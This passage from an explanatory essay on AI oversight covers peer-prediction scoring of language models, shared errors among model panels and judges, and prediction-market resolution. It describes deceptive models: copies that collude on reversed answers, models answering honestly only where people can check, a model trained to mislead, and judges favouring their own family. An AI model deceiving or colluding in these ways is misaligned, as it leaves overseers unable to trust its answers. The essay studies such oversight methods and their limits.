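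Miller and colleagues considered having other people rate the reviews, but objected that this only "pushes the problem of motivating effort and honest reporting up one level". Their own method also needs care at the end of a sequence, where the last customer has no later review to face. They deal with this by putting the final customers in a small ring and comparing their reviews with one another. (Self-resolving markets, which pay traders according to later reports instead of a real outcome, have a similar problem.)

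Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The main part of the score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. If people predict on average that 20% will say yes, and 30% do, "yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect its actual share to exceed the average prediction.

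*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, by Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), points out two weaknesses in the original guarantee. The guarantee requires a very large number of participants, and it ensures only that honesty is rewarded at least as much as other equilibria, so ties are possible.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. The researchers had invented one-third of the items, so they could tell when people falsely claimed to recognise something. The scores heavily penalised these claims, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites another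 study, in which participants in a peer-prediction game colluded on uninformative answers.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their conference slides of the same title introduce the method with a puzzle from a 1982 American college entrance test, which asked how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4, and even the person who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. We could therefore use people's predictions of one another's answers to learn who knows more, even if we couldn't solve the puzzle ourselves.

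The method for language models has five steps:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question separately.
2. One participant becomes the source and another the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's.
3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
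5. The process repeats for every pair of participants, and for every expert if there are several.

The expert never decides which answer is right. Its prompt includes both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers usually relate. The answers are typically 300–1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

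In a simpler case, two participants answer a yes-no question, both answers are equally likely, and honest participants agree 80% of the time. Before reading the source's answer, the expert gives each possible target answer a probability of 50%. Afterwards it gives 80% to the answer that matches the source's and 20% to the other. The source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a match and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 nats otherwise.

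| Behaviour | Chance of a match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 80% | 0.19 |
| Only the source reverses its answers | 20% | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their answers | 80% | 0.19 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 0.47 |

A participant who lies alone scores badly, but two who both reverse their answers score exactly as well as two honest participants. Always answering "yes" scores even higher, but only while the expert predicts as if answers were honest. Once the expert learns the pattern, it predicts "yes" with certainty before reading anything, so the source adds no information and scores zero. Learning doesn't help against reversal, because reversed answers carry just as much information as honest ones.

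### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. Theorem 1 is that if all the participants and experts share one prior, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another and equals 0.19 nats in the example. Disguising answers by a fixed rule can't increase mutual information, but reversing them leaves it unchanged, so honesty is not the only highest-scoring equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the expert works out whatever rule the participants are using. Otherwise, they could score 0.47 by always saying yes.

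Real models have different training data, so a shared prior is unrealistic. Theorem 2 instead assumes that the priors of all the participants and experts are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. With n participants and m experts, the condition is

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here ε is the most that anyone can gain by being the only one to lie, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about how likely an answer is.

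With four possible answers, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the condition requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof refers to a version with ε² in place of ε, which would raise these numbers. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. It also isn't obvious that a tiny model and one sixty times its size come from the same population. The theorems explain why the method might work, but evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

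Both theorems also cover only what one participant gains by lying while the rest stay honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out collusion.

### Why scoring alone can't single out honesty

A better formula wouldn't remove the tie between honest and reversed answers. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a mechanism with no information about the participants' prior can't always score honesty higher than an agreed relabelling, such as saying "good" for bad and "bad" for good.

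Suppose most restaurant meals are good in Northtown and most are bad in Southtown, its exact mirror image. Honest reviews from Northtown look just like reversed reviews from Southtown, so the mechanism has to pay the same for both. The same is true of honest reviews from Southtown and reversed ones from Northtown. No mechanism can always pay more for honesty than for reversal, because honest reviewers in Northtown would then have to earn both more and less than honest reviewers in Southtown.

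Kong and Schoenebeck then designed a mechanism in which honesty ties with relabelling but beats every other equilibrium where all participants use the same strategy. They consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) adds that relabelling takes as much effort as telling the truth. These are good arguments for strangers reviewing restaurants, but they are weaker for copies of one model, which can coordinate without communicating. A deceptive model might also have a reason to make the effort if it aims to make people believe the false answer.

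Asking the same participants many similar questions can help with other bad equilibria. According to *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), some methods of this kind make honesty a best strategy whatever the others do, provided the questions are alike. But Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) point out in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that these methods don't generally distinguish honest participants from ones who relabel every answer.

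Zheng and colleagues show that what a designer can elicit depends on what the designer already knows. Suppose the designer has the full statistics of everybody's reports, but the labels on one participant's answers have been removed. Honesty can be strictly the best response only if the designer can work out which answer is which. In the restaurant example, knowing that most meals in town are good would be enough. In the yes-no example, the designer would need the correct answers to a few questions, because both answers are equally common and swapping them changes none of the statistics.

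### Cheap signals and spot checks

Participants can also coordinate on something easier to observe than the truth. Gao and colleagues give the example of students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but its length is obvious at a glance. If students who read the essays agree on 80% of them, while everyone agrees on which half are long, a scorer that learns the pattern would give honest grading 0.19 nats and grading by length ln 2, or 0.69.

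Their theorems show that this problem is general. For any mechanism that works without knowing how the participants' information is distributed, there is some setting in which every student would prefer an equilibrium where nobody reads the essays. The mechanism uses only the relationship between the reports, which could come from the essays' quality or their length. Language models might coordinate in the same way on a style of reasoning or a popular misconception.

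A teacher can break the pattern by having teaching assistants grade a few essays at random and rewarding students who agree with them. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding students for the essays that no assistant checks, peer prediction and a fixed payment. They proved that, for all the mechanisms of this general kind that they knew of, the fixed payment needs no more checks than peer prediction, and often fewer, while giving a stronger guarantee. They had expected peer prediction to need fewer checks because it uses more information.

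For example, suppose that reading an essay takes effort a student values at 1 point, and earns 10 extra points if an assistant checks the essay. If unchecked essays earn a fixed number of points, reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check reaches 10%. Now suppose that the other students grade by length, and that peer prediction takes 5 points from anyone who disagrees with them on an unchecked essay. The chance of a check, p, must now satisfy 10p ≥ 1 + 5(1 − p), so it has to be at least 40%, and most of those checks are needed only to offset the incentive that peer prediction created.

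This is a strong argument for using trusted labels directly wherever they exist. But on questions beyond human ability, there may be nobody who can grade the answer. If a model can distinguish the questions people can check from those they can't, it could answer the first kind honestly and the second deceptively. Peer prediction is most useful when the alternative is a judge who can't be trusted on the question.

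### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair the damage. Four copies of the original Llama answered questions from a set of about 37,000, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

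After training on 120,000 such pairs, the model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It did better than when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, even though that judge was about 50 times larger than the expert. Correct answers were used only to measure the result, not to train the model.

The result is impressive, but three of the four participants were honest by design. The researchers also collected all the answers before training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. Qiu and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure. A harder test would let the model write new answers throughout training, which is how the model in Zhao and colleagues' confidence experiment learned to exploit a frozen scorer.

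In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5–20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

They explain this surprising pattern by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so it matters more whether the report is helpful or misleading. The pattern also held for a model from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' 2024 study that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people, rather than being instructed to lie.

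The theory doesn't fully explain these results. With only two participants, swapping the source and target should leave the score unchanged, because Bayes' rule gives

Pr(target given source) / Pr(target) = Pr(source given target) / Pr(source)

An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give an honest model and a deceptive one equal scores. Someone who knows the answer to the circle puzzle can predict that others will say 3, but 3 was easy to predict anyway, and the formula subtracts that advantage. Yet in tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Something the theory leaves out must cause the difference, perhaps inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities. A developer using these scores would be relying on this unidentified factor without knowing when it might stop working.

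The scores are also better at detecting deliberate deception than ordinary mistakes. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. It fell to 0.05 with a 1-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model judging the answers directly reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low when answers are either right or wrong, but this doesn't explain the negative correlation.

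Averaging over whole subjects gives clearer results. Models' average scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method also resisted deception better in scientific subjects, perhaps because models' priors differ less there. If so, the method works best where we can most easily check answers in other ways.

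### When honest participants are not a majority

The yes-no example shows why the mix of participants matters. Suppose there are four participants, the expert expects every pair to agree 80% of the time, and all the liars reverse their answers. Each participant averages 0.19 with others on its own side and −0.64 with those on the other side:

| Liars among the four | Honest participant's average | Liar's average |
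|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.64 | −0.08 |

The score favours the larger side. Qiu and colleagues found something similar using four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral 7B as the only expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better.

The result was different with a smaller expert, a 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM. Honest answers still scored higher when two of the four copies were deceptive. With three deceptive copies, the results conflicted, although the paper also describes the expert as still able to detect the deception. In a separate comparison, the researchers changed one participant from honest to deceptive while keeping the other answers fixed, and its score fell overall in every mix. This is encouraging for training because it suggests that each model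 would still gain by becoming honest. It is less useful to a developer who has one set of answers and must decide which to believe.

These results come from one participant model and two experts, so they don't establish that a weak expert protects against a dishonest majority. Qiu and colleagues also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and participants from different model families, to check that the method wasn't just rewarding similarity to the majority. Weaker experts again did better. But the deceptive models in these tests weren't trying to coordinate their lies, and even honest models from different families may share errors.

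### Trusting the expert

Qiu and colleagues claim, among other advantages, that the expert need not be honest. In theory this is right, because the method can also score experts on how well they predict, which makes accurate probabilities their best strategy. But Qiu and colleagues didn't use these scores in their experiments. They treated the experts as honest, on the grounds that weak models tend not to be deceptive.

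Qiu and colleagues explain in their slides why they need an expert. Their first attempt at handling dishonest participants rewarded Alice for predicting Bob's answer and for being hard to predict herself. She could exploit this by predicting Bob honestly and answering the question at random. They then added "a trustworthy interpreter Carol", who uses Alice's answer to predict Bob's, so that Alice no longer makes a separate prediction. Carol has to be honest and share Alice and Bob's prior. People don't share that prior, and we can't assume that another powerful AI is honest. Rewarding Carol for accurate predictions is meant to solve this, but it doesn't stop all three from colluding.

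A tiny expert is a sensible compromise. Nobody seriously expects a model with 135 million parameters to plan a deception, and a developer can freeze and publish it so that others can repeat the calculation. Trusting it not to lie is a much weaker assumption than trusting a strong judge to be right. It is also a weaker assumption than trusting a human rater to see through a persuasive answer, since the expert only has to predict text.

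But someone still has to choose the expert, and the correlations above show how much the choice matters. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several models on tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. Like choosing a layer for contrast-consistent search, this takes few labels but doesn't test the choice on questions nobody can answer.

The developer also has to trust that enough participants are honest, an assumption that is harder to defend. If three out of four models tell the same lie, a human judge who knows the subject can still side with the fourth, whereas peer prediction may punish it. The assumption is reasonable when the developer wants to catch one faulty model among several sound ones, but much less so if all the models went through the same flawed training.

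The slides propose making the group large and diverse, possibly by hiring people to answer alongside the models. This would make collusion harder, and is also meant to help when one participant, say Alice, knows something that nobody else does. If her information has no bearing on anyone else's answer, she earns nothing by disclosing it, but in a big enough group she can't be sure that nobody else knows it. Qiu and colleagues call these fixes "more like heuristics than robust solutions". The problem is most serious when a model has discovered something that humans can't, because the people in the group won't know it. Such a model might earn more by answering as those people would.

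## The choice of model families and the problem of shared errors

Any scheme that counts agreement as evidence, including peer prediction and a simple majority vote, can reward models for making the same mistake, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Agreement is strong evidence only when errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Someone therefore has to choose models that are different enough for their errors to be roughly independent.

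### What five votes are worth

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chance is 41.0% for exactly four and 32.8% for all five, so the majority is right 94% of the time.

Now suppose that half the time all five models copy a single draw, so that one answer gets five votes. Each model is still right 80% of the time, and testing the models one by one would not reveal the copying.

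| | Independent errors | All copy one draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 94% | 87% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 15% |

The last row matters most to a developer, who can see that the models agree but not whether they are right.

A standard formula converts n votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

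Here ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the copying example ρ is 0.5, so the five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to just under two.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system, without discussing it with each other, and ran each program on a million random cases.

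Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees.

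Supporters of the technique, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion as they had.

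Majority voting reduced failures a great deal, but far less than it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. A single program failed about 700 times per million cases on average, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. Based on the published failure counts, independent errors would have reduced that to about one.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several vendors in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different vendors and languages did not eliminate shared failures, but having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of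 failures from 387 to 131 per million.

### How often language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, we should expect more agreement than random picking would produce, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever their cause.

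The overlap can be even greater in specialised subjects. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The models' majority answer was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the sentences where at least 80% of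 people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

The newest models do no better on this measure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The table shows their results below those from Kohli and from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels:

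| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The best case for trusting agreement between models comes from mathematics, where wrong answers can differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. The model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those solutions. Two wrong models will seldom give the same number, but on a yes-or-no question they always give the same wrong answer.

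### Does similarity grow with capability?

Most of the evidence suggests that models from different families still share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same after accounting for developer and, where known, architecture.

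These studies used models that are now old, and newer results are less uniform. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that replacing an OpenAI and a Google model with their September 2026 successors raised the correlation between the two companies' models' scores only from 0.91 to 0.92. On a different measure, the newer pair correlated at only 0.61. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that two models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as two from 2024. But agreement with human readers grew by almost the same factor, and the study couldn't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

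Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same error. Suppose judges make independent errors on 4% of pairs, and the key is wrong on another 4%. Each judge will appear 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.46. For judges that appear 66% accurate, the same faulty key would produce a correlation of only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately reversing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among their weaker judges. The calculation predicts this, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect on the strongest judges.

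### Who counts as different

People usually choose a varied panel by taking models from different companies, which helps in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap among 17 models that interpret images, and roughly reconstructed the families just by grouping models with similar errors.

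In other cases, a model's maker is a poor guide to which models share its errors. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel were all of models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more like a Gemma model's than a smaller Qwen model's. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public information connecting the two models.

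Whoever picks the panel of models therefore has to be trusted, and may not have the information to pick well. The person who chooses the second compiler in diverse double-compiling, a test for tampered software, has a similar responsibility.

### Judges that prefer their own kind

Shared errors cause a different problem when one model grades another. If both models arrive at the same wrong answer, the judge will mark it correct. If only the judge is wrong, it may mark the other model's correct answer wrong. Kim and colleagues saw both effects when they used one model's answers to grade the rest. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. This is a serious weakness in a method for supervising systems more capable than their judges.

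Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models' answers to difficult questions. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

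A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open model families judged their own and each other's answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so a Qwen judge could choose them often without being biased. The study therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel.

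A judge model that prefers its own answers is not always biased. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a review of this research, describes self-preference as real but small and inconsistent. On tasks with checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. In one test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards models from their own families, even after controlling for how strict each judge was. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding model names made little difference to medical judges' preference for their own answers.

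### Where the shared errors come from

If several developers train on the same web pages, their models can learn the same errors, though *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that later training removes some common misconceptions. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can copy errors more directly. A company could also distill another company's model without outsiders knowing.

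Later training may contribute too. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training on preference data, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training run was short and used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about commercial models, which may share far more data.

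The questions themselves are another cause. The students in 1986 had no common web-scale training set, yet they had trouble with the same geometry. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that they erred in the same direction on the same questions, and that models from the same family were not noticeably more alike. It notes that shared text, the questions and a faulty answer key would all produce this pattern, so the cause can't be identified from the correlation alone. Test settings can also matter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) traced some apparent patterns to a shared random seed or prompt, and others to one small model's preference for certain answer letters.

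### What might make a panel more independent

The most direct remedy would be to deliberately train models differently, but nobody yet knows how much difference is enough. Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. Their early results suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough.

Mixing existing models is easier. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding five weak judges to six frontier ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three. Independent errors help only if the judges are also accurate, since random guesses are independent too.

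A developer can also vary the question instead of the model. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had one model write several interpretations of a question and answer each, then chose the final answer by vote. With older models, this often worked better than combining different models. It should help most when the question is ambiguous, and much less when the model has a fact wrong.

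Weighting the votes seems less promising. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and also tried estimating each judge's reliability from the votes alone. The best stable result closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead proposes choosing panel members based on a model of how their errors are related, but the developer must first estimate those relationships.

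### Measuring similarity without an answer key

Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. If we count only the chosen answers and each question has k options, two models with accuracies a and b have an expected agreement of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

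Anyone can measure observed agreement from the votes, but calculating expected agreement requires the models' accuracies and therefore the right answers. Suppose two equally accurate models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If both are 89% accurate, their similarity is 0.02, close to the 0 expected if they were independent. If both are 80% accurate, it is 0.42, and if both are 60% accurate, it is 0.66. The votes are equally consistent with all three cases. Methods that estimate accuracy from votes alone usually assume that errors are independent, but whether they are is the question at issue.

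Knight and Leveson also needed an answer key, so they compared the students' programs with a 28th version that had already passed several million tests. They criticised two earlier experiments for accepting an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, because such a test can't reveal an error that both programs share.

Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted examples for estimating accuracy and choosing a voting method, but that many can't establish that shared errors are rare. In the five-model calculation, independence implies that all five are wrong 0.03% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, a developer would need to test the models on about 9,400 questions with known answers and find none that all five got wrong. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental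 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that experiments can't justify independence at that level of reliability and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

The result may not carry over to new subjects, either. The share of questions on which every model in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer was zero on 60 competition problems, 3% on graduate-level science, and 14% on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. A developer who had tested only the competition problems might have concluded that shared errors were not a concern. Developers would have to extrapolate even further for questions that nobody can answer.

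People also write the answer keys, so the measured correlation leaves out the errors models share with people. This affects comparisons with human panels. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. But the key was the majority view of the same group of raters, so a mistake most of them shared was never counted as an error.

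Forecasts avoid this problem because their outcomes eventually become known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. However, the study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). By that definition, the errors of two perfect forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance would have a correlation of 1, so much of the reported correlation may reflect unpredictable events rather than shared mistakes. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

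A developer who can't measure independence can still use disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separate programs controlled the flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. This requires less trust than a majority vote because a mismatch between two programs, or two graders, reveals an error even if their mistakes aren't independent. A developer could similarly send disputed answers to a person, but would still have to decide what to do with answers all the models agree on.

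## Who or what declares the outcome: markets, voters and proof checkers

A developer who doesn't trust agreement between models can sometimes wait and see which of them was right. If a model forecasts that a company will sell some of its bitcoin by the end of May, nobody has to judge its reasoning, because by June the company either has or hasn't. The model's ability to persuade a rater doesn't affect whether the sale happened. But somebody still has to word the question, choose the resolution source that declares the outcome, and settle any disputes.

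### From an event to a verdict

The simplest scheme collects forecasts, waits for the outcomes, and calculates a score such as the Brier score. Yuan and colleagues used past outcomes this way to train a better forecaster. A prediction market adds money by letting traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents. People with better information profit by correcting the price, and nobody has to assess their arguments.

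Polymarket is one of the largest prediction markets. Most of its competitors settle disputes themselves, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026. Polymarket instead uses UMA, a service that lets the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed outcomes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) and Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

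1. Polymarket publishes a question with rules, which typically give a deadline and a source.
2. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit.
3. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, between two hours and two days, it becomes final.
4. If challenges continue, UMA's token holders vote over two to four days. The more tokens someone commits, the more their vote counts.
5. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners.

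Few questions reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%, and Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. A developer who trained a model on football results would hardly notice the problem. But disputes tend to arise over less clear-cut events, and much of what people want AI systems to judge is not clear-cut either.

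Polymarket can also clarify its rules after trading has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of them made after the software had created a request for an outcome but before anyone had proposed one. The software can create the request well before the event, so these clarifications weren't necessarily late. The blockchain doesn't record when the answer became known, so we can't tell from these data how many clarifications came too late to be fair.

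Even a clearly named source can be wrong. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a market on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts by a certain date. The rules named a tracking website as the source. It showed more than $3 billion, but that figure was based on false claims by the department, so whoever settled the market had to choose between following the rules and going by what had actually happened.

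### A sale that didn't count

In late May 2026, Strategy, a company that held more than 800,000 bitcoin, sold 32 of them for about $2.5 million. Polymarket had a contract, with more than $60 million in trading, on the question "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?", which used the company's former name. In a filing on 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had made the sale between 26 and 31 May.

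According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), traders challenged two proposals to settle the contract as "No", which sent it to a vote. Polymarket said in a note that nothing had confirmed the sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not qualify. Token holders could choose "No" if they thought the announcement mattered, "Yes" if they thought the sale itself mattered, or "Too Early" if they found the rules too vague. They chose "No" in early June.

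A forecaster who had given the sale a 90% chance would get a Brier score of 0.81 under this verdict, compared with 0.01 if we scored the forecast against the sale itself. A model trained on many such verdicts would learn to forecast what the voters will decide, much as the human simulator in the diamond story predicts what people will believe.

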